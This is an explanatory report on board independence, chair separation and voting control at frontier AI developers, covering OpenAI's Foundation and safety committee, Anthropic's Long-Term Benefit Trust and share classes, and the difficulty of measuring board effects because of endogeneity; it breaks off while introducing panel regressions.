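# Board independence, CEO-chair separation and safety oversight at frontier AI developers: what the evidence can show

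## What do boards do, and what counts as independence?

A board of directors holds final authority over a company. Shareholders elect the directors, who meet a few times a year and choose a chief executive to run the company between meetings. Economists and lawmakers have long argued about who should sit on boards.

That argument now extends to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If one of these models caused serious harm, much of it could fall on people who own no shares in the developer. Reformers often respond by proposing more directors without ties to management, a chair who is not also the chief executive, and limits on the founders' control of the votes. Whether such changes could make a developer safer depends partly on what boards can do.

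### What a board decides

In the United States a board's powers come from state law, usually that of Delaware, where a large share of big companies incorporate. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business must be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, executives nearly always run the business under the board's direction. They hire staff, set prices and decide what to build, while the board keeps a few large decisions, such as whether to merge or issue shares and who should be chief executive. Adams (2017), in *Boards, and the Directors Who Sit on Them*, summarizes the board's job as hiring, firing, advising and monitoring the chief executive.

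Directors describe their job a little differently. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) reviews surveys by Demb and Neubauer in which 75% of directors said they set strategy and overall direction. Only 45% said their job included overseeing top management, and 26% mentioned hiring and firing it. About 4% of respondents were American, so the results mostly reflect boards elsewhere. Older fieldwork in the United States found that boards gave advice and acted in a crisis, but did little else. They have probably become tougher since, as companies now dismiss chief executives more often.

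Shareholders vote on directors at the annual meeting, normally on a slate with as many names as there are seats. According to *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014), the chief executive at the very least approves that slate, and shareholders almost always elect it. The exceptions are the rare contests in which dissident shareholders nominate their own candidates. By default, Delaware law also lets the holders of a majority of the votes remove a director at any time without cause. A company can limit this power with a staggered board, where only some directors come up for election each year and shareholders need cause to remove one early.

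### Monitoring and advising

The standard explanation for boards is the agency problem, in which managers run a company that other people own and may put their own interests first. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that directors would not watch over other people's money as they would their own. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) gives the modern version. Owners could in principle give managers a contract that rewards good work, but somebody has to write it and check the results. A shareholder with a tiny stake has little reason to do this, since the other shareholders would get nearly all the benefit, so the board does it instead.

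Directors have interests too, which moves the problem up a level. A director may benefit from a reputation as a sharp monitor, but also from a reputation for not making trouble for chief executives, and Hermalin and Weisbach point out that these two incentives conflict. The chief executive also has a strong incentive to win the board over and keep the job. Adams notes that directors are not legally the shareholders' agents and need not do what a majority of shareholders wants. That gives a board some room to turn down a profitable project that it thinks is dangerous.

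Boards both monitor and advise chief executives, and monitoring can get in the way of advising. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models this conflict, and Adams and colleagues set out a simplified version. A chief executive has a project whose best size is *a*. The board can work out *a*, but only if she first tells it about the project. She would like the project to be *b* larger than *a*. If the final size is *s*, the board's loss is (*s* − *a*)² and hers is (*s* − *a* − *b*)².

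If the board always makes the decision, the CEO does best by telling it everything. When the board is informed, it picks *s* = *a*, and her loss is *b*². An uninformed board has to pick the average value of *a*, which raises her expected loss to *b*² plus the variance of *a*.

The result changes once the model assumes that the CEO dislikes losing control of the decision and that the board must make an effort to take it from her. An informed board gains more from taking over, so it tries harder, which gives her a reason to withhold information. She still informs a less independent board, because its advice is useful and the risk of losing control is small, but she stops once the board's independence passes a certain level. Among the boards she will inform, the most independent one gives the firm the highest expected profit.

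So the readiness to overrule that makes a director a good monitor can also make them a poor adviser, because nobody confides in them. In a related model by Harris and Raviv, which Adams and colleagues also review, it is better to put company insiders in charge when they know much more than outsiders and their bias is small relative to what they know. Both models are about the size of investments, and both measure success by profit. Applying them to safety is an extrapolation, but a plausible one, because it requires only a chief executive who knows of a hazard and would rather not have the board stop the project. Many European countries assign monitoring and advising to separate boards, which may sometimes be the better design under the Adams and Ferreira model.

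### Independence under the listing rules

An independent director, in the formal sense, is one without a job at the company and without a disqualifying financial or family tie to it or its managers. The New York Stock Exchange, or NYSE, requires a majority of such directors on the board of a listed company. The board itself must determine that each of them has no "material relationship" with the company, and some ties settle the matter. A director is not independent if:

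- the director worked for the company in the last three years, or a close relative was an executive officer there in that time;
- the director or a close relative received more than $120,000 directly from the company in any twelve months of the last three years, leaving aside directors' fees and some pensions;
- the director or a close relative has certain ties to the company's auditor;
- the director or a close relative was, in the last three years, an executive officer at another firm while one of the company's current executives sat on that firm's pay committee;
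- the director works for a firm, or a close relative is an executive officer of one, that did business with the company worth more than $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years.

Directors can have some ties to the company and still pass the NYSE tests. Owning a lot of stock does not by itself disqualify a director, because the NYSE is concerned with independence from management, which a large investor may well have. Serving as interim chief executive does not disqualify a director afterwards. The company's donations to a charity that a director runs do not count as business payments, although the company must disclose large ones.

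The majority rule is fairly recent. NYSE previously required independence only of the audit committee, according to vLex's *Proposed New Corporate Governance Listing Standards by the New York Stock Exchange*. The exchanges wrote the majority requirement themselves after the Enron and WorldCom frauds and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a federal law on corporate accounting and oversight. CCBJ's *NYSE Corporate Governance Requirements Finalized* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission approved the NYSE version on November 4, 2003, after revisions to bring it broadly into line with the rules of Nasdaq, the other large US exchange. Nasdaq also combines a majority requirement with a judgement by the board and a list of disqualifying ties, though some of its thresholds differ.

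NYSE exempts a company from some of its board independence rules if one person, group or company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors. Such a company, which NYSE calls a controlled company, does not need a majority of independent directors or independent committees to choose nominees and set executive pay. It still needs an audit committee of at least three independent directors. A company that goes public has a year to reach an independent majority. The rules do not apply to private companies, including AI developers that have not listed their shares.

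Formal independence has recently gained more weight in court. Delaware amended its corporation law in March 2025, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the changes in February 2026, according to Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). If a listed company's board has found a director independent under exchange rules, judges now apply a heightened presumption that the director is independent. *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption* (Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, 2026) describes the first case decided on the basis of that presumption. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a claim that shareholders had brought on the company's behalf over directors' and managers' pay, because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to judge the matter itself.

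### Independence of judgement

None of this establishes that a director will challenge management. According to Adams, an independent board is in theory one whose members think independently enough to question management, but in practice regulators and researchers look for members without measurable conflicts of interest. Such conflicts are much easier to check for than independent thinking.

Coles and colleagues call directors "co-opted" if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Such directors may pass every NYSE independence test and still feel some loyalty to the chief executive who helped appoint them. Co-opted directors made up an average of 0.47 of the board across large, medium and small US listed companies from 1996 to 2010. Independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office made up 0.35 of the average board, and it was their presence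 that was associated with closer monitoring.

A director's appointment date is a crude proxy for loyalty, and many co-opted directors are presumably capable of saying no to the chief executive. Still, by this measure, the 2002 reform itself raised co-option at companies that lacked an independent majority, because most of them complied by adding new directors under the sitting chief executive. And where a founder has been chief executive from the start, almost every other director is co-opted by definition.

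### The chair, the votes and the company's purpose

CEO duality means that one person is both chief executive and chair of the board, while CEO-chair separation means that different people hold the two roles. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* (2023) lets companies choose either arrangement, since one person may hold any number of offices unless the company's governing documents rule it out. Boards whose chair is not independent often pick a lead independent director, who heads the outside directors and typically runs their meetings without management.

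Voting control is the power to decide shareholder votes, and a shareholder can have it while owning far less than half of the company. This is usually done with dual-class shares, where one class carries more votes per share than the other. If a founder owns 10% of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else holds shares with one vote each, the founder has 100 votes for every 90 held by the others. That is about 53% of the total, enough to elect the whole board under ordinary majority voting and to make the firm a controlled company.

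A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. This legal form does not by itself change who elects the directors.

### What a board would have to do to prevent a harm

A "better" board could be one that improves financial performance, safety processes or safety outcomes. Researchers measure financial performance with profits, share prices or Tobin's Q (the market value of a company's assets divided by their book value). Safety processes include tests, policies and committees, while safety outcomes are whether harms and dangerous events happen. For example, checking before release whether a model can help with cyberattacks is a process, and whether anyone then uses the model to attack a hospital is an outcome.

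Most research on boards is about financial performance, partly because what directors do in the boardroom is hard to observe. As Adams and colleagues explain, researchers instead compare the make-up of boards with company results. Those results are a poor measure of safety, because delaying a risky product may cost money but prevent an accident. Safety processes are a better measure, and a board can order them directly, but a company can have an impressive safety committee that has no effect on its decisions.

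To prevent a harm, a board must learn of the danger in time, have the authority to act, be willing to act, and see its decision carried out. If these steps were unrelated, a board with an 80% chance of succeeding at each would succeed at all four about 41% of the time.

Learning of the danger may be the hardest part of a board's oversight. Adams and colleagues doubt that boards can detect managers' wrongdoing directly, and think that at best they depend on auditors, regulators and sometimes the press. Employees who raise concerns rarely take them to outside directors. Sherron Watkins, the best-known whistle-blower at Enron, went to the chief executive. Federal rules require the audit committees of listed companies to provide a confidential channel for employees' concerns about accounting and auditing, but the NYSE rules add no equivalent for safety.

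The law gives the board authority over the company, but the company's charter can assign some of the board's powers to others. A shareholder with voting control can also usually replace directors who act against the shareholder's wishes.

Independence rules are mainly meant to make directors more willing to challenge management. They do this indirectly, by removing some of the reasons a director might have to go easy on management, but other reasons remain. In a model by Warther, which Adams and colleagues review, a director who voices doubts about the chief executive risks losing the seat if the rest of the board disagrees, so several directors could share a worry and all keep it to themselves. The friendly-boards argument also applies here. If the chief executive tells a more willing board less, a reform that increases directors' willingness also leaves them less informed, and its net effect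 on safety could be positive or negative.

Outside directors have other jobs and seldom have their own staff, so a board that orders a halt relies on the executives it has just overruled to carry it out, and learns mostly from them whether the work has stopped. The board can dismiss a chief executive who will not comply, provided it has a replacement and the people who do the work will follow that person.

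## Who controls the boards of frontier AI developers?

The table describes six developers as of November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, except where it gives an earlier year. A dash means that a point is unresolved, not that the company lacks the feature.

| Company | Chief executive | Chair | Independent majority | Who controls the votes for directors | Board safety committee, and what it may order |
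|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Bret Taylor (2025) | Yes (2025), though no exchange rules apply | The OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% | Safety and Security Committee, at the Foundation; may halt a release |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei, the company's president | Yes | Long-Term Benefit Trust for four seats, founders for three | Safety and risk committee; power over releases unclear |
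| Alphabet (Google DeepMind), 2025 | Sundar Pichai | John Hennessy, an independent director | Yes | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together | – |
| Meta, 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg | – |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | – | – | Elon Musk | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Satya Nadella | Satya Nadella | Yes | No single holder | – |

Founders dominate the voting at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. Page and Brin at Alphabet and Zuckerberg at Meta own shares with ten votes each, so they can outvote all other shareholders while owning much less than half of their companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 on terms that concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Microsoft has one vote per share and no dominant holder, so its shareholders could in principle combine their votes to replace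 the board.

These four boards also oversee much besides AI. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, whose directors must cover it in the same few meetings a year as search, advertising and cloud computing. AI is nearly the whole business at OpenAI and Anthropic, and each has given an unusual body the power to choose most or all of its directors.

### OpenAI and its Foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later added a commercial arm. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the Foundation holds 26% of the company's equity and can appoint and remove all of its directors.

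The Foundation alone can appoint OpenAI's directors, a power that a 26% stake would not normally bring. Microsoft held 27% after the same restructuring, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, but cannot appoint any directors. Inferring control of OpenAI from the size of the shareholdings would therefore wrongly point to Microsoft.

OpenAI could not settle these terms by itself. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it is based, had legal oversight of the change, and each negotiated conditions. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, and Delaware's announced terms of her own. Between them, the two sets of terms include these:

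- The Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays at the Foundation and can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

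OpenAI's rule about shareholders' interests goes further than the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, because it bars directors from considering returns when they decide safety or security questions. It would be hard to catch a director breaking this rule, though, since one who is worried about revenue can usually find another reason to favor a release.

The committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. For example, if the committee thinks the company's tests overlooked a way to misuse the model, it can stop the release without having to show that management broke a rule.

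The committee does not have to approve releases, however. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities in its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group ordinarily assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and that decision stands unless the committee acts.

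Because the committee can intervene but releases don't require its approval, it has to notice a problem and act on it before the launch, or else withdraw a product that customers already use. If its approval were required, management would have to bring it the evidence and wait for a decision.

The Foundation's board, which oversees the company, has largely the same members as the company's own board. According to Transformer, the only difference between the two in October 2025 was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

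The Foundation's most important power is removing the company's directors, but the overlap weakens this threat because most of the Foundation's directors would have to remove themselves. Kolter and Christiano do not have this conflict, but they cannot outvote the rest of the Foundation's board. Christiano's observer seat may be more useful for getting information, since he can hear directly what management tells the company's directors.

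The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. If halting a release cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work, which includes research into disease. So even a director who owned no shares would have a legitimate reason to hesitate before halting a release.

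Outsiders cannot easily tell how these arrangements work in practice. OpenAI is not publicly traded, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law interviewed by Stokel-Walker, points out that such organizations do not have to publish very much. The terms may also change. One critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them should the structure make it harder to go public at a good price.

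### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but two separate bodies share control of its board. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The other is Founder LLC, a limited liability company that belongs to seven of Anthropic's co-founders. Their powers come from different classes of shares, which International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists from the prospectus:

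| Class of share | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which has the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | A few special matters | No |
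| N | Mostly strategic partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The board has seven seats. The Trust fills four, and the holders of the Class F and Class A shares elect the other three. The single Class F share outweighs all the Class A shares combined, so the founders can decide those three elections as well. Public investors therefore cannot choose any director without the founders' agreement.

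The Trust took several years to reach this position. When Anthropic described the design in 2023, the Trust could elect only some of the directors, and the company promised it a majority within four years. It gained that majority when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to Anthropic's announcement at the time. He joined Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. By September 2026, a draft of the prospectus listed the two Amodeis and an as yet unnamed director for the three seats outside the Trust's control.

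The Trust is supposed to have five trustees, but published lists of them disagree because the membership has changed so often. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 and left in August. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) has the most recent list. On October 21, one seat was vacant and the other four were held by Stubbs, Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

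Shah is the only remaining trustee of the five Anthropic's board chose in 2023. Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. Sitting trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company, without a board vote. Anthropic pays trustees only for their time and service, and they hold none of its shares. The Trust would therefore lose no money if a release were halted, unlike OpenAI's Foundation.

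Trustees can still have other reasons to stay on good terms with management. Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But a rule against owning shares does not cover a trustee's hopes of future employment, and neither do stock exchange tests of directors' independence, which mainly concern past and present ties.

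The Trust has no direct power over Anthropic's models or its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to NDTV Profit, the Trust can elect and remove directors but cannot dismiss him. To stop a release he wanted, the trustees would have to persuade the four directors they elect, who could outvote the other three. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and try again. That could take much longer than an order from OpenAI's committee, perhaps too long if the launch were only days away.

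The Trust's designers expected it to stay out of day-to-day decisions. In the 2023 description, the board makes the most important decisions, and the trustees influence it through appointments and advice. For example, the Trust could ensure that the company's leaders have an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks, rather than put being first to market above everything else. The Trust also had a right to notice of some actions that could significantly change the company. Notice would help the trustees learn of a problem, but it would not give them a right to refuse consent.

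### The founders' share

Founder LLC casts its Class F vote by majority vote of its members. Each founder still in it has one vote, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the votes on general matters, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario and Daniela Amodei would need two of the others to vote with them. This spreads power more widely than at Meta, where Zuckerberg alone can decide, though all seven co-founded the company and have worked together for years.

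Their financial stake is far smaller than their voting power. The Amodeis each own about 1.3% of the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). The prospectus lists similar numbers of shares for the other five, so the seven together own roughly 9%. These are Class A shares, whose votes come on top of the 50.1%.

In an ordinary dual-class structure, a founder's votes usually depend on the shares the founder keeps. The founder in the earlier example owned 10% of a company in ten-vote shares and so had about 53% of the votes. If that founder sells half of the shares, and they convert to one-vote shares on sale, as they typically do, the founder is left with 50 votes against the other shareholders' 95 and loses control. Anthropic's Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many Class A shares the company issues, and the founders' own sales do not reduce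 it. However, a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC.

Large investors cannot outvote the founders. Alphabet owns nearly 10% of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11%, counting all the shares the company may still have to issue, but both hold non-voting stock. Their shares generally convert to Class A shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer, but that buyer would get only part of the 49.9% of votes that the founders can already outvote.

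### Anthropic's board and its committees

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs the board. Either her own job or her brother's would be enough for her to fail the stock exchanges' independence tests. Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. According to Financial Express, independent directors make up a majority of the board and hold every seat on its audit and compensation committees.

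Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on its nominating and governance committee, so the committee is not made up entirely of independent directors. Nasdaq allows this because Anthropic counts as a controlled company. It qualifies through the Trust's power to elect most of the board, according to a Reuters report on the prospectus, published by KSL. The exemption was written mainly with dominant shareholders in mind, but Anthropic has it because of a trust with no financial interest in the company, and it allows a founder to serve on the committee. Her seat may matter less than it would elsewhere, because the Trust decides who fills four of the seven places on the board.

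The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Narasimhan has long experience of getting medicines through regulatory approval, which may be as useful on the committee as knowledge of AI.

It is much less clear what the committee can order. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus did not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar he interviewed, did not recall seeing an explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. Anthropic's directors could presumably stop a release, since a board has authority over the whole business. But a written agreement with a state official sets out the power of OpenAI's committee, and Anthropic's committee has published nothing comparable.

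### How the founders or the Trust could lose control

The founders' Class F share ends if Founder LLC has too few members for too long. Members can lose their place by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause" to remove them. If fewer than three members remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F share and the employees' Class E shares for nothing. The process takes at least 540 days, or about a year and a half.

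It may also take decades to start. Five of the seven founders would have to leave first, and The Straits Times reports that successors to the founders count as well. Until then, the group could shrink to three people, two of whom could control the vote if a simple majority still decided it.

Once the founders' share is gone, Anthropic will switch to a staggered board, with three groups of directors of similar size serving three-year terms. Ordinary shareholders would then gain a majority of the general votes, but they could use it to elect only some of the directors each year.

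The Trust has no fixed end date, but others can change its powers without its consent. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could do so, and the required supermajority rose as the Trust gained seats. John Morley and other lawyers helped Anthropic with the structure. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the designers' account in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, justifies the rising threshold as a commitment that grows as the technology becomes more powerful. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes, but its announcement did not give the required shareholder percentages.

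Anthropic's prospectus has shifted attention from investors to founders and employees. In June 2026, before the prospectus was public, Fortune described a paper that identified a supermajority of investors as the group able to terminate the Trust. After reading the published prospectus, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the Trust with employees' help. Employees vote on such special matters through their Class E shares, and their number of votes depends almost entirely on how many of their ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

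If that reading is right, the people best placed to override the trustees all work at the company the trustees are supposed to check. An override would still not be easy, because employees may well side with the Trust, particularly in a dispute over safety, and Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties. But the trustees would have to consider the possibility of an override before using their powers against the founders. The Trust's control of four seats is probably strongest in disputes that split the founders or the staff.

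Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that a holder with no commitment to its mission acquires the Trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but the new holder could choose the directors who interpret them.

### Turning the boards into data

Researchers who compare many companies need to reduce each board to a few numbers. The simplest way is to record 1 if a board has a feature and 0 if it does not. Applied to the six developers, two common codes give this result:

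| Company | Independent majority | Chair separate from chief executive | Who could replace most of the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | The Foundation |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | The Trust |
| Alphabet | 1 | 1 | Two founders acting together |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | The chief executive |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | Shareholders acting together |
| SpaceX | – | – | The chief executive |

All five companies coded for an independent majority have the same code, so this variable cannot explain any difference in safety between them. A researcher could instead use the share of directors who are independent. At Anthropic, that would be four or five out of seven, since the Amodeis cannot count as independent. This measure would still leave out who chose the independent directors and who can remove them.

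The code for a separate chair varies across the five companies, but it gives Anthropic and Alphabet the same value. Alphabet's chair is an independent director, while Anthropic's is an executive who reports to no outside shareholder and whose brother runs the company. If the code required an independent chair, Anthropic would change from 1 to 0, and the number of companies with the feature would fall from three to two. In such a small group, one reasonable change of definition could reverse a finding.

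Meta and Microsoft get identical codes even though their shareholders have very different power over the chief executive. If enough Microsoft shareholders opposed Nadella, they could elect a new board to replace him, whereas Meta's shareholders would need Zuckerberg's own votes to do the same.

Adding a code for voting control would distinguish Meta from Microsoft, but it would be hard to apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Foundation would count as a minority shareholder under a code based on ownership, because it has only 26% of the equity, but as a controlling one under a code based on the right to appoint directors. At Anthropic, the researcher would have to choose between the founders, who can decide general votes, and the Trust, which can choose most of the board. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's entry should describe the company's board or the Foundation's, which has two members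 who have no vote on the company's board.

A more refined measure can also misclassify directors. Coles and colleagues' test would count all four of the Trust's directors as co-opted because they joined after Dario Amodei became chief executive, even though the Trust elected them and he cannot remove them.

None of these codes covers the decision to release a model. Including it would require at least two entries for OpenAI, because the chief executive or his delegate ordinarily makes the decision, but a committee of the Foundation can overrule it. The prospectus does not make clear what to enter for Anthropic.

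## Why can companies with different boards not simply be compared?

Even with a perfect measure of board independence and data on thousands of companies, researchers could not learn what independent directors do for a company just by comparing companies that have many with companies that have few. Companies choose their boards, often for reasons that also affect their results. Economists call this problem endogeneity. Roberts and Whited (2011), in *Endogeneity in Empirical Corporate Finance*, consider it arguably the most important problem in their field, and warn that it can make a good arrangement look harmful.

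In an invented example, 100 sound companies would each earn 10 without an independent board, and 100 troubled ones would each earn 4. An independent board adds 1 to the earnings of either kind. Investors press the troubled companies to reform, so 80 of them have independent boards, compared with 20 of the sound ones.

| | With an independent board | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Troubled companies | 80, earning 5 each | 20, earning 4 each |
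| Sound companies | 20, earning 11 each | 80, earning 10 each |
| Average earnings | 6.2 | 8.8 |

Companies with independent boards earn 2.6 less on average, even though the board raised earnings at every company that has one. Without independent boards, the companies in the left-hand column would have averaged 5.2, which is still 3.6 below the right-hand column. This −3.6 is the selection bias, the gap that would exist even if boards had no effect. Adding the true effect of +1 gives the observed −2.6.

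More data would not help. With 200,000 companies in the same proportions, the gap would still be −2.6, and the researcher would only be more confident in it. Comparing troubled companies with other troubled companies, and sound ones with sound ones, would give the right answer, but the researcher would need to know which are which. Safety comparisons have the same problem, because a company that does more dangerous work may appoint a tougher board and also have more accidents.

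### Three forms of endogeneity

The comparison in the example is biased because the companies differ in a way that was not measured. Roberts and Whited calculate this bias by multiplying the unmeasured factor's effect on the outcome by the difference in that factor between companies with and without independent boards. Soundness adds 6 to earnings, and 20% of companies with independent boards are sound, compared with 80% of the rest, a difference of −0.6. Multiplying 6 by −0.6 gives a bias of −3.6, as before. In real data the unmeasured factor might be the chief executive's talent, which affects profits but does not appear in any database.

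Endogeneity can also come from reverse causation, where the result influences the board. A company that expects a hard year may bring in independent directors to prepare for it. Its earnings then fall just as its board becomes more independent, and a researcher could easily blame the new directors. Roberts and Whited give a similar example about takeover defenses. Companies with many of these defenses tend to have low market values, but this may be because managers of low-value companies adopt them to protect their jobs.

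The remaining form involves the company's history, because past performance shapes the present board. Wintoki, Linck and Netter write in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance* that researchers often overlook it. One way to look for it is to test whether a company's performance today is related to its future board. Next year's board cannot have caused this year's profit, so a relation suggests that boards adjust to results. Wintoki and colleagues found such a relation for board size and for whether the CEO also chaired the board. They also found that boards tended to be less independent two years after good results than after bad ones.

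### How good results weaken a board

Why would success make a board less independent? Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, go through a bargaining model that they first published in 1998. It runs as follows:

1. A new chief executive of unknown ability runs the company for a while, and the board sees the earnings.
2. The board revises its estimate of her ability. It may replace her with someone from a pool of untried candidates.
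3. If it keeps her, the two sides bargain over her pay and over who will fill the vacant board seats.
4. The new board decides how closely to monitor her. Closer monitoring makes it more likely to get private information about her ability.
5. If that information is bad enough, the board dismisses her. Whoever is then in charge produces the next period's earnings.

The estimate in step 2 is a weighted average of what the board believed before and what it has just seen:

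new estimate = (*τ* × old estimate + *κ* × signal) / (*τ* + *κ*)

Here *τ* is the precision of the old estimate and *κ* is the precision of the signal, where precision is one divided by the variance. Ability is the level of earnings the board can expect from her, on a scale where an average replacement is 0. If the board's initial belief and the first earnings are equally precise, earnings of 1 raise the estimate from 0 to 0.5, and earnings of 2 raise it to 1.

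Good results also give the board less reason to spend effort on monitoring, because an inquiry is less likely to change who is in charge. Suppose the board's private information would be as precise as the first earnings. The chance that it would be bad enough to justify a dismissal is about 11% with an estimate of 0.5 and below 1% with an estimate of 1.

The bargaining then changes the board. A chief executive with good results is hard to replace, so she can ask for more pay and for directors who are less inclined to monitor her. She wants such directors because she enjoys being in charge and does not want to be dismissed. The continuing directors think their own level of vigilance is about right and lose very little from a small move away from it, whereas each extra dollar of pay costs the company a dollar. If their loss were the square of the distance from their preferred level, for example,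 a shift of 0.1 would mean a loss of only 0.01. In the model, every chief executive who survives the first review ends up with a less independent board than the one that kept her.

A chief executive with poor results has no such leverage. The board may dismiss her before any bargaining starts, unless it rates her ability somewhat above the average replacement's. She has to be rated above average because the board knows less about a newcomer, who could turn out to be very good and can be dismissed later if not. In practice, a weak chief executive who stays may have to accept more independent directors.

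The model therefore predicts that independence falls after strong results and over a chief executive's tenure. Adams and colleagues review evidence that mostly fits this prediction. Boone and others found that boards were less independent where the chief executive had served longer or owned more shares. Baker and Gompers, however, found a slightly positive but statistically insignificant relation between independence and tenure.

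Bargaining may not be the only reason a company's results affect the makeup of its board. Successful companies grow, and Wintoki and colleagues point out that larger companies tend to need different boards. The model also describes a chief executive who gains bargaining power through good results. A founder with voting control has that power whatever the results, so the model probably describes Microsoft better than Meta.

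### If every company already has the board that suits it

Selection can also hide an effect completely. Suppose that three companies would do best with 40%, 60% and 80% independent directors, respectively. Each earns 10 at its best share and loses 1 if it is 10 percentage points away, 4 if it is 20 points away, and so on with the square of the distance. If each company has its best share, all three earn 10, and a comparison shows no relation between independence and earnings. Independence still affects earnings, since a law that moved the first company from 40% to 60% would cut its earnings from 10 to 6.

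Now suppose that the company with 80% is in a harder business, where it earns only 6 even with the best board. Independence then looks bad for profits in the comparison. But if that company copied the more profitable company's 60% board, its earnings would fall from 6 to 2. Adams and colleagues use a similar example to warn against telling a company to copy the boards of more successful ones without asking why it chose its own.

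A finding of no relation could therefore mean that boards don't matter, or that they matter so much that companies have taken care to get them right. Hermalin and Weisbach call the second reading an equilibrium interpretation. If companies are in equilibrium, a rule that changes their boards will at best leave profits unchanged. Such a rule might help companies that are out of equilibrium, but its supporters should explain why those companies had not already made such a profitable change.

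That challenge has reasonable answers. Companies make mistakes, and it may be years before they lose out to competitors as a result. In the 1998 model, the bargain also depends on how much the chief executive enjoys keeping her job, so the resulting board is not simply the one shareholders would pick. Adams and colleagues accept that surviving companies need not be optimal, but they doubt that a flaw which has survived competition will have a quick fix.

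The equilibrium argument is even weaker for safety, because the people an accident would hurt usually have no part in choosing the board. Even if every company had found the most profitable board for itself, that board would not necessarily be the best one for those people.

### Following the same companies over time

One way to deal with unmeasured differences is to follow the same companies for several years. Such data form a panel, and researchers typically estimate an equation like this:

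yᵢₜ = α + βXᵢₜ + γZᵢₜ + ηᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the performance of company i in period t, Xᵢₜ is its board structure, and Zᵢₜ stands for measured characteristics such as size and debt. The constant α is the same for every company. The term ηᵢ covers all the fixed traits of the company that affect performance, such as a good location, and εᵢₜ is the remaining, unexpected part of performance in that period. The researcher wants to estimate β, the effect of board structure on performance.

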